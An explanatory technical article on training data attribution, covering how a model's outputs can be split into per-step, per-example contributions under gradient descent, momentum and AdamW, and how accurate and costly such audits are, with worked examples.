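# Auditing a training run to show which training examples shaped a model: accuracy and cost

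## What does it mean to audit a training run?

Auditing a training run means retracing how a neural network learned and working out how much each training example contributed to what the network now does. This is part of a field called training data attribution. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the field to the statistics of linear regression, where a single outlier can pull a fitted line arbitrarily far from the other points and statisticians wanted a way to find such outliers. Most methods in the field exist because retraining a large network without a suspect example takes about as long as the original training did, whereas refitting a line without a suspect point takes almost no time.

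### The training loop

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten categories. What it computes depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained a small image classifier called ResNet-9 many thousands of times. This section uses one of those runs as an example. The parameters start at random values. The training data are 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The computer passes a batch of 512 pictures through the network. A loss function turns each output into a number, which is high when the correct category has a low score. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each parameter, how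 steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new parameters. In its plainest form it is

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

where the learning rate is a number that sets the size of the change. In the example run it climbs from zero to 0.5 over the first five passes through the data and then falls steadily back to zero. One update of this kind is a training step. The 25,000 pictures fill about 49 batches and the run makes 24 passes, so the finished network is the product of nearly 1,200 steps, and each picture took part in 24 of them.

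The batch gradient is an average of 512 gradients, one per picture, so the change at each step splits into 512 shares. Per-step accounting depends on this split, which is more complicated with the optimizers used in practice. The ResNet-9 run used momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward with decreasing weight, so a picture from step 100 still moves the parameters at step 101 and for some time afterward. AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models, also averages past gradients, rescales each parameter's update separately, and shrinks the parameters a little at every step.

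A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step, sometimes with the optimizer's internal averages beside it.

### Contribution and removal

An audit begins with a query, which is an input together with the output or loss that the auditor wants to explain. Suppose the trained network scores "cat" highest for a photograph of a dog. The auditor can ask two different questions about any training picture.

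One is how much the picture contributed along the path that training took. The "cat" score had some value before step 1 and changed a little at every update. An auditor who has the records can divide each change among the pictures that contributed to it, then add up each picture's shares. This gives a per-step influence sum, in which the model's output equals its starting value plus the contributions from each example at each step. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) derived such a sum for AdamW in *ExPLAIND*, and they stress that their scores apply to one specific run, with its own random start and batch order.

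The removal effect of a training example is the difference between the model's score on a query and the score it would have had if the example had never been in the data. The second score belongs to a model that nobody has trained. Hammoudeh and Lowd write the effect as the loss on the query after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. Two runs on identical data produce different models when their random starts or batch orders differ, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the effect over the randomness of training. They take the probability that a model trained on everything classifies the query correctly and subtract the same probability for a model trained without the example. "Removal" can also have a narrower meaning, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes work in which researchers remove an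 example from a single training step but leave its other appearances alone. All this work assumes that the remaining data stay fixed, which is false when a model's own behaviour determines what data it receives next.

Measuring an example's contribution and estimating the effect of removing it can give different answers, and Eichin and colleagues warn against reading their scores as causal claims. The two are easy to confuse because both require gradients of the same examples at the same steps, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) groups methods for either purpose under one name, trajectory-based attribution.

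Which answer matters depends on who is asking. A developer who traces an unwanted behaviour usually plans to delete data and retrain, and so needs the removal effect. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, safety auditing and the diagnosis of poisoned data (examples planted to manipulate a model) among the uses. An outside auditor examining a system already in use, for example in medicine or criminal justice, has to account for one particular model, so a record of how that model came about may be more relevant. The choice is awkward for a rights holder. Eichin and colleagues hope that attribution will help to credit and pay the people who wrote influential data, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) names pricing as an existing use. But if two people wrote nearly the same text, removing either version may change almost nothing, and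 a payment based on removal effects would leave both with nothing. *On the Fragility* also notes that researchers have rarely considered participants who deliberately manipulate their scores, which participants would have reason to do once money depends on the scores.

### Measures of accuracy

In principle, an auditor can easily check a per-step influence sum by comparing it with the trained model's output. The difference between the two is the reconstruction error. If the model's score is 2.31 and the sum is 2.28, the error is 0.03.

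For classifiers, Eichin and colleagues also report decision agreement, the share of test inputs for which the reconstructed and real scores rank the same category first. This measure is coarse. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4, the decisions agree even though the reconstruction is much less confident. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all categories, where p is the model's probability and q is the reconstructed probability. In this example it is 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.23. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

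None of these metrics measures removal effects. Measuring those requires comparison with retrained models, usually through the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. An attribution method assigns every training example a score for the query. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, commonly half of it each time, and trains a fresh model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS measures how well these predictions rank the retrained models.

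A made-up case shows the arithmetic. The method scores six training examples as A = 4, B = 2, C = 1, D = 0, E = −1 and F = −3, and the evaluator trains four models, each on three of the six.

| Retrained model | Trained on | Predicted output (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E | 5 | 1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 2 | A, D, F | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
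| 3 | B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 4 | C, E, F | −3 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 |

Spearman rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Models 2 and 3 have swapped ranks, so S = 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ordering gives 1, an ordering unrelated to the truth gives about 0, and a reversed one gives −1. The evaluator repeats the calculation for many queries and averages the results to get the LDS.

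The score depends only on order, so it is unaffected by how far the predictions in the table are from the actual outputs in size. A single extreme value can affect it more. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that every prediction is a sum over a whole subset, so one training example's badly inflated score can spoil the prediction for each subset that includes that example.

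Four models would be far too few in practice. Park and colleagues put the number needed at 100 to 500. Each subset also needs several runs, because the method is meant to predict the average outcome, and a single run is a noisy estimate of it. Vary and colleagues measured this noise by training ResNet-9 on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, 40 times on each half with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial parameters, the batch order and other chance elements of a run). For the median query, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. The ratio was much lower for two language models, 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small, perhaps because those runs started from an already trained network.

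This noise limits how high the score can go. Vary and colleagues show that when results are averaged over R seeds per subset, noise divides the true correlation by √(1 + ratio/R), in the version of the LDS that uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of ranks. With five seeds, a common choice, perfect predictions would therefore score only about 0.77 for a typical CIFAR-10 query, compared with 0.98 for BERT. LDS scores from different experiments are comparable only if the noise is similar or the evaluator has corrected for it.

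### The price of leaving one example out

The direct way to measure a removal effect is to remove the example and retrain the model. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, is the reference standard because it follows the definition of a removal effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that it requires no assumptions about the model or the learning procedure, whereas every gradient-based estimate in their survey requires some. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also treats the change in loss after retraining as the natural ground truth, but approximates it because retraining takes so much compute.

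A data set of n examples needs n training runs besides the original. For the full CIFAR-10 training set that is 50,000 runs, which would be enough only if training were deterministic. With random variation, the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an estimate with standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example, or n/σ² for the whole set. Feldman and Zhang calculate that 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1 would take millions of runs. Even that precision is poor for the purpose, because an error of 0.1 is presumably larger than the effect of most single examples. In ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they estimated influence by a method that takes less computation and found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image shifted the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. These pairs involved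 2.92% of the test images.

The effects can still be detected with enough runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a leave-one-out experiment on a small network trained on a table of measurements of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual mean outputs approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. Hundreds of runs for each removed example are feasible for a network that small, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that almost no one outside industry can train a leading model even once.

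The usual way to avoid retraining once per example is to remove examples in groups. Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data and compared, for every example, the models that had seen it with those that had not. Each run gives information about all the examples, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset. They used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. This method measures a slightly different quantity, the effect of an example on a model trained on 30% less data. The LDS saves runs in the same way. Removing groups also creates a problem for the LDS, because related examples often have a larger effect together than their separate effects add up to, and a sum of individual scores cannot represent the excess.

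### Units of cost

Comparing an audit with any of this requires a common measure, and researchers use several. A gradient evaluation computes the gradient for one example at one setting of the parameters. The ResNet-9 run described above took 600,000 of them (24 passes over 25,000 pictures). Counting gradient evaluations makes a comparison independent of hardware. A GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor working for an hour, is closer to a measure of financial cost, but hours on different processors are not interchangeable. Eichin and colleagues, for example, trained their small models on a 20-gigabyte share of an Nvidia A100 and ran the audits on an H200 with 140 gigabytes.

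Storage can be the tighter limit. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of GPT-2 small takes about half a gigabyte, and so does the gradient of a single example. Keeping one full gradient for each of 233,000 examples, the smallest collection that Li and colleagues used, would take roughly 115 terabytes. Storing more can also save time. An evaluator who keeps all the models from a leave-one-out experiment can answer a new query by running it through each model, without further training.

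For an auditor, the most informative way to express an audit's compute is probably as a multiple of the compute used in the original training run. Vary and colleagues trained ResNet-9 12,000 times, each time on half the data, which took about 6,000 times as much compute as training once on the full dataset.

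## How can a prediction be written as a sum over training steps and examples?

The per-step influence sum uses a rule from elementary calculus that the change in a quantity over an interval equals its average slope times the length of the interval. By applying this rule to every training step, an auditor can divide the finished model's output into pieces that each belong to one step and one training example. The algebra is short for plain gradient descent, but momentum and AdamW make it longer and require some choices about how to divide the credit.

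### A single step

Write f(θ) for the network's output on the query, where θ is the whole list of parameters, and θₛ for the parameters after s steps, so that θ₀ is the random start. The final output is the starting output plus the change at every step:

final output = f(θ₀) + Σₛ [f(θₛ₊₁) − f(θₛ)]

This is true for any network and any optimizer, because every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. We still need to explain one bracket.

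A training step jumps from θₛ to θₛ₊₁ without passing through anything in between. The auditor fills the gap with a straight line, made up of the points θₛ + t(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ) with t running from 0 to 1. At each point the query has a gradient ∇f, which lists the slopes of the output instead of the loss. Multiplying each slope by the change in the same parameter and adding up the products (a dot product, written ·) gives the rate at which the output changes along the line. The update θₛ₊₁ − θₛ is the same everywhere on the line, so only the gradient needs averaging:

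f(θₛ₊₁) − f(θₛ) = (average of ∇f along the line) · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

This is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but a computer can only estimate the average from a finite number of points.

Under plain gradient descent the update is itself a sum, with one term for each example in the batch. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so the change in the output splits in the same way:

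contribution of example k at step s = −(η/b) × (average of ∇f along the line) · ∇Lₖ(θₛ)

Here η is the learning rate, b is the number of examples in the batch, and Lₖ is the loss on example k. The example's gradient is evaluated only at θₛ, because that is the gradient the optimizer used to move the parameters. The query's gradient is averaged over the path from θₛ to θₛ₊₁, because it changes along the way.

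Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ². A training step moves θ from 1 to 0.6, and the two examples in the batch contribute −0.3 and −0.1 to this update of −0.4. The slope of θ² is 2θ, which falls evenly from 2 to 1.2 as θ moves, so its average is 1.6. The output changes by 1.6 × (−0.4) = −0.64, which matches the direct calculation 0.36 − 1. The first example's share is 1.6 × (−0.3) = −0.48, and the second's is 1.6 × (−0.1) = −0.16.

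With a single parameter, each example's share of the change always equals its share of the update, so the ratio here is three to one. In a real network, the shares also depend on the query. An example may move some parameters a lot and still contribute almost nothing if the query's output barely depends on those parameters. Two examples can also push the output in opposite directions, so the total change may be small because large contributions cancel.

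### From continuous training to real steps

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a sum of this kind for an idealised form of training. His interest was in how neural networks relate to kernel machines, an older family of models that store training examples and predict by comparing a new input with each of them. The comparison uses a similarity function called the kernel. Domingos let the learning rate shrink toward zero, until the separate jumps merge into a smooth curve. On the curve, the output for the query changes at the rate

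−Σₖ L′ₖ × (∇f(query) · ∇f(example k))

where L′ₖ is the derivative of the loss on example k with respect to the network's output for that example. The dot product is large when a small change in the parameters would alter both outputs in the same direction. Adding up this similarity over the whole curve gives what Domingos called the path kernel.

To reach the standard form of a kernel machine, Domingos had to take the loss derivatives out of the sum, so he averaged them using the similarities as weights. As he notes, each example's coefficient then depends on the query, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. An auditor can ignore this difficulty, because the contributions add up whether or not the result counts as a kernel machine. It matters more for Domingos's broader conclusion that deep learning does not discover new representations of the data and relies instead on the gradients of a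 predefined function. The theorem does not seem to support that much, because the path kernel uses gradients at parameter values that training produced, and nobody can calculate the similarity of two photographs until the run is over.

Domingos extended the result to batches, by counting an example only when it is in the batch, and to penalties added to the loss. He thought it probably held for other variants of gradient descent but did not prove it. He also left open how well it describes training with larger steps, though he argued that a smooth curve is generally a good approximation because learning rates have to be small, for example 0.001. In Vary and colleagues' ResNet-9 run, described in the previous section, the learning rate reached 0.5.

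In the same year, four researchers at Google arrived at a similar formula while looking for a practical tool. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, called their method TracIn. They began with training that uses one example per step. In that case nobody needs a gradient to divide the credit, because any fall in the query's loss at a step belongs to the one example the optimizer used there. The examples' totals then add up exactly to the fall in loss over the whole run. With batches this breaks down, and Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its members. They settled for an approximation that uses the query's gradient at the start of the step:

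TracIn(example k, query) = Σ (η/b) × ∇L_query(θₛ) · ∇Lₖ(θₛ), summed over the steps with k in the batch

This is the earlier formula for plain gradient descent, applied to the query's loss, with the sign reversed and a single gradient in place of the average. A positive score means the example lowered the loss. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. The error at each step is on the order of the squared length of the update. In the θ² example, the slope at the start is 2, so the shares would be −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to −0.8 instead of −0.64. The same paper includes a version that needs less computation and uses only a few saved checkpoints.

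Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the approximation. They kept each training example's gradient fixed at θₛ for the whole step and let only the query's gradient vary along the line. This divides a batch's effect exactly, which Garima and colleagues had not been able to do. They call the resulting similarity the exact path kernel. Its derivation is the same as the one above for a single step, with each example's loss gradient written as L′ₖ times the gradient of the network's output. The result holds for any learning rate, and they argue that practical training steps stray far enough from Domingos's smooth curve to cause significant error in the earlier formulas.

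Most of the difficulty in their paper comes from wanting a true kernel, which has to treat its two inputs alike. But a photograph gets a different gradient depending on whether it is the query or a training example, and it may be both. They therefore label every input "training" or "query", and the label determines where to evaluate the gradient. Writing the whole network as one kernel machine requires two more conditions. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which they arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output must also stay constant throughout training. A classifier meets this condition if its outputs are logarithms of probabilities, since the loss is then minus the output for the correct category, and its derivative is −1 for that category and 0 for the others at every step. Without a constant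 derivative, the result is a separate kernel machine for each step.

A per-step influence sum needs neither condition. If the untrained network gives different outputs for different queries, the auditor starts the sum for each query from its output on that query.

### Momentum and AdamW

Bell and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to optimizers that compute each update from present and past gradients, but they did not work it out for AdamW. Eichin and colleagues did so in *ExPLAIND*, and their theorem requires writing out AdamW's update rule in full.

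AdamW maintains two running averages for every parameter. The first moment m is an average of past batch gradients, and the second moment v is an average of their squares. When a new batch gradient g arrives,

new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

where β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly old values fade. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. AdamW corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β₁ⁿ and v by 1 − β₂ⁿ at the nth step, which gives m̂ and v̂. The update is

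θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η × λ × θₛ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero. All these operations apply to each parameter separately.

Since m is a weighted sum of all the batch gradients so far, and each batch gradient is a weighted sum over examples, the update again splits by example. With some of the paper's symbols replaced by simpler ones, the theorem is

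final output = f(θ₀) − Σₖ Σₛ Qₛ · Eₛₖ − Σₛ Qₛ · Wₛ

where

Qₛ = average of ∇f along the line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁

Eₛₖ = Σᵢ cₛᵢ × wᵢₖ × ∇Lₖ(θᵢ) / (√v̂ + ε), summed over the steps i ≤ s at which example k was in the batch

Wₛ = ηₛ × λ × θₛ

The query-side average Qₛ is the same as in plain gradient descent, but Eₛₖ, the part of the update that comes from example k, is different. It includes every gradient computed for the example so far, each at the parameters the model had at that step. The factor wᵢₖ is the example's weight in its batch, usually one divided by the batch size. The coefficient cₛᵢ equals ηₛ(1 − β₁)β₁ˢ⁻ⁱ / (1 − β₁ˢ⁺¹), which combines the current learning rate, the decay of older gradients and the correction for starting the momentum average at zero. The divisor √v̂ + ε is the one AdamW used at step s, even for gradients from earlier steps.

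An example therefore contributes to the output even at steps where it is not in the batch. With β₁ = 0.9, a common setting, a gradient takes effect with 10% of its weight at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. It takes seven steps to apply half the weight and 22 to apply 90%. Each part is paired with a different Qₛ, so the same gradient can raise the query's output at one step and lower it at another. For examples in the last batch of a run, only a tenth of the gradient's weight enters the sum, because training ends before the rest is applied.

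The term with Wₛ contains the effect of weight decay on the query, which the theorem doesn't assign to any example and which can be large. Eichin and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 4,000 addition problems modulo 113, with weight decay that shrank every parameter by 0.4% per step. The contributions of the data and of weight decay grew together and both peaked near step 1,700. In the last phase before the network reached perfect test accuracy at step 1,939, weight decay had the larger influence, so an audit that listed only training examples would have omitted more than half of the influence on the outputs in that phase.

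For gradient descent with momentum the theorem keeps its shape and Eₛₖ becomes simpler:

Eₛₖ = ηₛ × Σᵢ βˢ⁻ⁱ × wᵢₖ × ∇Lₖ(θᵢ)

This version does not divide by a second moment. It also omits the factor of 1 − β, so with β = 0.9 and a constant learning rate each gradient eventually acts with ten times its original weight. Weight decay passes through the momentum average too, and Wₛ becomes ηₛ × Σᵢ βˢ⁻ⁱ × λ × θᵢ, a sum over past parameters. Eichin and colleagues used this form for their own ResNet-9, which distinguishes cats from dogs and was trained with a peak learning rate of 0.1.

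Tracing every old gradient back to its example requires a complete history of the run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by analyzing single steps. It divides the change in the query's loss at one step into a contribution from each example in the current batch, one from the first moment carried over from earlier steps, and one from weight decay. The total is still exact, but the contribution from earlier steps is not broken down by example.

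They also write each contribution as a product of three numbers: the length of Qₛ (how sensitive the query is), the length of the example's part of the update, and the cosine of the angle between the two. Because AdamW divides by √v̂, an example's gradient has to be large compared with recent gradients to give it a large part of the update. Eichin and colleagues tested how the cosine relates to memorisation in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They placed text sequences in a simulated batch at saved checkpoints and measured how well each sequence's own update aligned with its gradient as a query. The cosine averaged 0.3 to 0.4 through most of training for memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for memorised sequences that occur less often, and 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorised. These figures describe hypothetical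 steps and are probably rough, because each group had 32 sequences and the simulation used an estimated second moment and no first-moment term.

### Losses, margins and kinks

The query can be a raw output f or any differentiable function h of the outputs. For h, the auditor replaces ∇f in Qₛ with the gradient of h(f), and by the chain rule everything else stays the same. Eichin and colleagues list the loss, a single category's score, the difference between two scores and the activations inside the network among the quantities that can replace f. Eₛₖ and Wₛ describe how the parameters moved and do not depend on the query, so the auditor can reuse them for all of these quantities.

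For a classifier, the natural quantity to explain is often the margin, which is the difference between two scores. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the auditor wants to know what raised the "cat" score relative to the "dog" score, and a training picture that raised both equally contributes nothing to the margin. The decision, meaning which category comes first, has no useful gradient because it stays constant under small changes to the parameters and then switches abruptly. An auditor who wants to explain a decision therefore has to work with the margin.

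The theorem requires the output to be continuously differentiable in the parameters, and many networks don't meet this requirement. A ReLU, one of the most common building blocks, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of zero, where the slope is undefined. Eichin and colleagues treat such points as exceptional and assign the slope a suitable value there, as software for training networks already does.

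Kinks look harmless on both sides of the sum. For training examples, the auditor needs the gradient the optimizer used, which already includes any value the software assigned at a kink. For the query, a straight line between two parameter states normally crosses a kink at an isolated point, which cannot affect an average along the line. Only a line that ran along a kink for some distance would cause trouble, and that would require an exact coincidence among the parameters.

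### What the shares take for granted

Requiring the sum to be exact fixes the total but constrains the individual shares very little. In the θ² example, an auditor could assign the entire −0.64 to the first example and nothing to the second, and the sum would still have no reconstruction error. The reasoning behind a particular division has to justify it, and that reasoning involves a choice in two places.

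One such path is the straight line. Bell and colleagues note that a path which changes one parameter at a time is equally valid and yields the same outputs. The examples' shares can differ, however. Suppose the output is the product of two parameters, and one training step moves both from 1 to 2. The first example moved only the first parameter, and the second example moved only the second. The output rises from 1 to 4. Along the straight line, the output's slope with respect to each parameter averages 1.5, so each example receives 1.5. If the path changes the first parameter and then the second, the slopes are 1 and 2, so the examples receive 1 and 2. The opposite order reverses the shares.

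Moving either parameter alone would have raised the output by 1. The remaining 1 comes from moving both, and the choice of path determines how it is divided between them. A straight line treats all parameters alike and doesn't require choosing an order for them, but the model never passed through the points along it during training. The amount that depends on the path shrinks as the steps get smaller. Ten steps of 0.1 would have left about 0.1 in total that depended on the path, so this choice matters mainly when learning rates are high.

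The other choice concerns AdamW's second moment, and smaller steps do not help with it. Eichin and colleagues expand m into the gradients of individual examples but treat v̂ as a given number, although the same gradients formed it. At the first step of a run, both averages start from zero, so after bias correction m̂ is the batch gradient g and v̂ is g². If ε and weight decay are negligible, the parameter moves by η, whatever the size of g. Suppose two examples contribute 3 and 1 to a batch gradient of 4. With √v̂ fixed at 4, the method credits them with three quarters and one quarter of the move. But without the second example, the gradient and √v̂ would both have been 3, and the parameter would have moved just as far. The same is true if the first example is missing.

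*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* accounts for this dependence by following a small change in one example's gradient through both running averages, including its effect on v̂, because the aim is to estimate what would happen if the example were missing from a step. For the first step just described, this gives zero for each example. Zero is correct for estimating the effect of removal, but the two contributions then don't sum to the actual move of η. An auditor who wants contributions that sum to the model's output has to hold something fixed, and v̂ is the convenient choice. In the single-step version in *Don't Forget!*, the factor by which training shortens unusually large batch gradients could also be held fixed, since it too depends on all the examples in the batch together.

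*Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of unusually large activations in Transformers, uses another exact way to divide an AdamW update. It calculates the update AdamW would have made if the current gradient had been zero, and attributes that part to the optimizer's stored state. It attributes the difference between the actual update and this one to the current gradient, and again treats weight decay separately.

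The two conventions can give considerably different results. For example, Eichin and colleagues used β₁ = 0.7 and β₂ = 0.9 for a small classifier of handwritten digits. With these values, if a parameter late in training has m and v both equal to 1 and the next batch gradient is 3, the new m is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and the new v is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The parameter therefore moves by 1.6/√1.8, or 1.19 times the learning rate. Under the *ExPLAIND* convention, past gradients account for 0.52 of this and the current batch for 0.67. Under the convention of *Which the Eye Fears*, the stored state accounts for 0.7/√0.9 = 0.74 and the current batch for 0.45. Both splits add up to 1.19, but only the *ExPLAIND* convention gives the current batch the larger share.

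## How closely does the sum reproduce the trained model, and how many points per step does it need?

Each share in the per-step influence sum is a dot product with Qₛ, the average of the query's gradient along the line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. This average has no closed form for a real network, so the auditor estimates it by averaging the gradient at several points on the line, a method called supersampling. If the records of the run are complete, the error in this estimate is usually the main source of reconstruction error.

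### Error within a single step

In the θ² example, θ moves from 1 to 0.6 and the output changes by −0.64. The simplest rule is to cut the line into m equal pieces and use the slope at the start of each. With one point, which is the approximation TracIn uses, the estimate is −0.80. With 10 points it is −0.656, and with 100 points it is −0.6416. The error is 0.16/m, so each further correct digit takes ten times as many points. A single point in the middle of the line, at θ = 0.8, gives exactly −0.64. The slope of θ² falls evenly along the line, so the slope at the middle, 1.6, equals the average slope.

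The same calculation works for a network. At each point on the line, take the dot product of the query's gradient with the whole update. This is the rate at which the output changes there. If the rate varies smoothly, the error of the left-end rule is about

(rate at the start − rate at the end) / 2m

In the example, the rate goes from −0.8 to −0.48, which gives an error of −0.16/m, as before. An auditor can therefore estimate the number of points needed from two gradients. Reducing the error to 0.001 here takes 160 points.

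The rate changes a lot within a step if the update is long or the output curves strongly. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) give δᵀKδ as the part of the change that the one-point estimate leaves out. Here δ is the update and K is half of a weighted average of the output's second derivatives along the line, with the most weight near the start. In the θ² example, δ is −0.4 and K is 1, so the estimate leaves out 0.16. Because δ appears twice, doubling the length of the update quadruples the omitted part if the curvature stays the same.

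A small learning rate does not guarantee an accurate sum. Ruscio and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 135 million to 600 million parameters with Adam, which is AdamW without its separate weight decay. Each model learned to classify the sentiment of texts and then, over 128 further updates, the topic of news articles. The researchers measured how each of these further updates changed the loss on the sentiment task, particularly the part of that loss that rises when the model gives less probability to the sentiment answers as a group. In one run of Pythia-410M, with a learning rate of only 0.000005, the one-point estimates added up to a fall of 0.464 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), but the loss rose by 0.136. In a run of Qwen3-0.6B, the estimates added up to a rise of 8.47 nats, and the actual rise was 10.54.

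Most individual updates were less of a problem. Ruscio and colleagues looked at 19 updates that raised the old loss by more than 0.05 nats, taken from an evenly spaced sample of Pythia and SmolLM2 runs. In 17 of them, the gradient at the start of the step explained most of the rise. In one of the other two, the one-point estimate gave only about half of a rise of 0.0996, and the curvature term accounted for the rest to within 0.00003. For a single update of another model, OLMo, they report a one-point estimate of −0.130 and a real change of +0.288. Errors like these are rare, but small errors add up if they mostly have the same sign, as they did in these runs.

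### Tests on complete training runs

Bell and colleagues made the first numerical checks of the exact formula. They generated 1,000 data points for each of three classes in 100 dimensions and trained a network with one hidden layer on them, using the whole data set at every step. With 100 points per step, the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision, the limit of the computer's number format. This is surprisingly accurate, since 100 evenly spaced points should reduce the one-point error by a factor of only about 100. The updates were probably so short that the one-point error was already small.

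Bell and colleagues' second network was a convolutional one, a type built for images, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The number of points per step mattered a great deal for this network. They plotted the sum against the network's real outputs for 1, 10 and 200 points per step, and only a careful estimate of the average gave a close match. They did not report a number for the remaining error.

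Both networks were trained with plain gradient descent. Eichin and colleagues tested their extended theorem on three models that used more realistic optimizers, momentum for ResNet-9 and AdamW for the other two.

| Model and task | Training examples | Steps | Decision agreement, 10 points | Decision agreement, 100 points | KL divergence, 10 points | KL divergence, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
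| ResNet-9, cats and dogs (CIFAR-2) | 10,000 | about 475 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-layer Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 4,000 | 1,939 | 0.748 | 1.0 | 0.885 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 5,120 | 20 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every decision of all three models. With 10, it was nearly as good for the two image classifiers but gave a different answer from the Transformer on a quarter of the problems. Eichin and colleagues do not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the Transformer's run had nearly 100 times as many steps as the MNIST run, so more errors added up. The Transformer also chooses among 113 possible results instead of two or ten, so a small error in the scores can more easily put the wrong one first.

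These experiments are very small. The MNIST run made one pass through 5,120 images in 20 batches of 256, and its network reached 93.55% test accuracy. The Transformer has roughly 100,000 parameters. The results show that the formula and the software are correct for momentum and AdamW, but they are weak evidence about how many points a large model would need. Eichin and colleagues report figures only for 10 and 100 points, so 30 might have been enough for the Transformer. They used 100 points in the rest of their work, including for simulated single updates of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The error there was also small.

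The zeros in the last column also call for some caution, because once the errors in the scores are small, the KL divergence falls with their square. Ten times as many points should then make the divergence about a hundred times smaller, which would take the Transformer from 0.885 to about 0.009. This estimate is rough because 0.885 is not a small divergence. An auditor who wants to explain a shift of a few hundredths in one score would need the error in that score, which is not in the table.

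### Better rules than more points

Researchers had met the same integration problem before anyone applied it to training examples. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced Loss Change Allocation to measure how much each of a network's parameters contributes to the fall in its loss. The method multiplies each parameter's movement at a step by the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, so it needs the same average gradient along the same line. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) used a similar sum and suggested adding points between two updates if the total differed too much from the actual change in loss.

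Lan and colleagues placed and weighted the points better by using Simpson's rule, which averages the gradients at the start, middle and end of the line with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. The end of one step is the start of the next, so the rule needs only two new gradients per step. After each step they compared the estimated change in loss with the real one. If the difference was 0.001 or more, they halved the intervals and tried again.

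Lan and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and optimizer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three runs of each. The one-point estimate always exaggerated the fall in loss, by 75% in the best case and by 4,250% in the worst, where the estimate was more than 43 times the real fall. Simpson's rule reduced the error in the total to between 0.001% and 0.27%. Lan and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to positive curvature. The loss tends to bend upward along an update, so it falls less than its slope at the start of the step would suggest. Estimates for the language models of Ruscio and colleagues mostly erred in the same direction.

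The choice of rule strongly affects accuracy. If the output in the example were θ⁴ instead of θ², the step from 1 to 0.6 would change it by −0.8704. One hundred left-end points give −0.8767, and a single midpoint gives −0.8192. Simpson's rule, with three points, gives exactly −0.8704 because it is exact whenever the slope is a polynomial of degree three or less.

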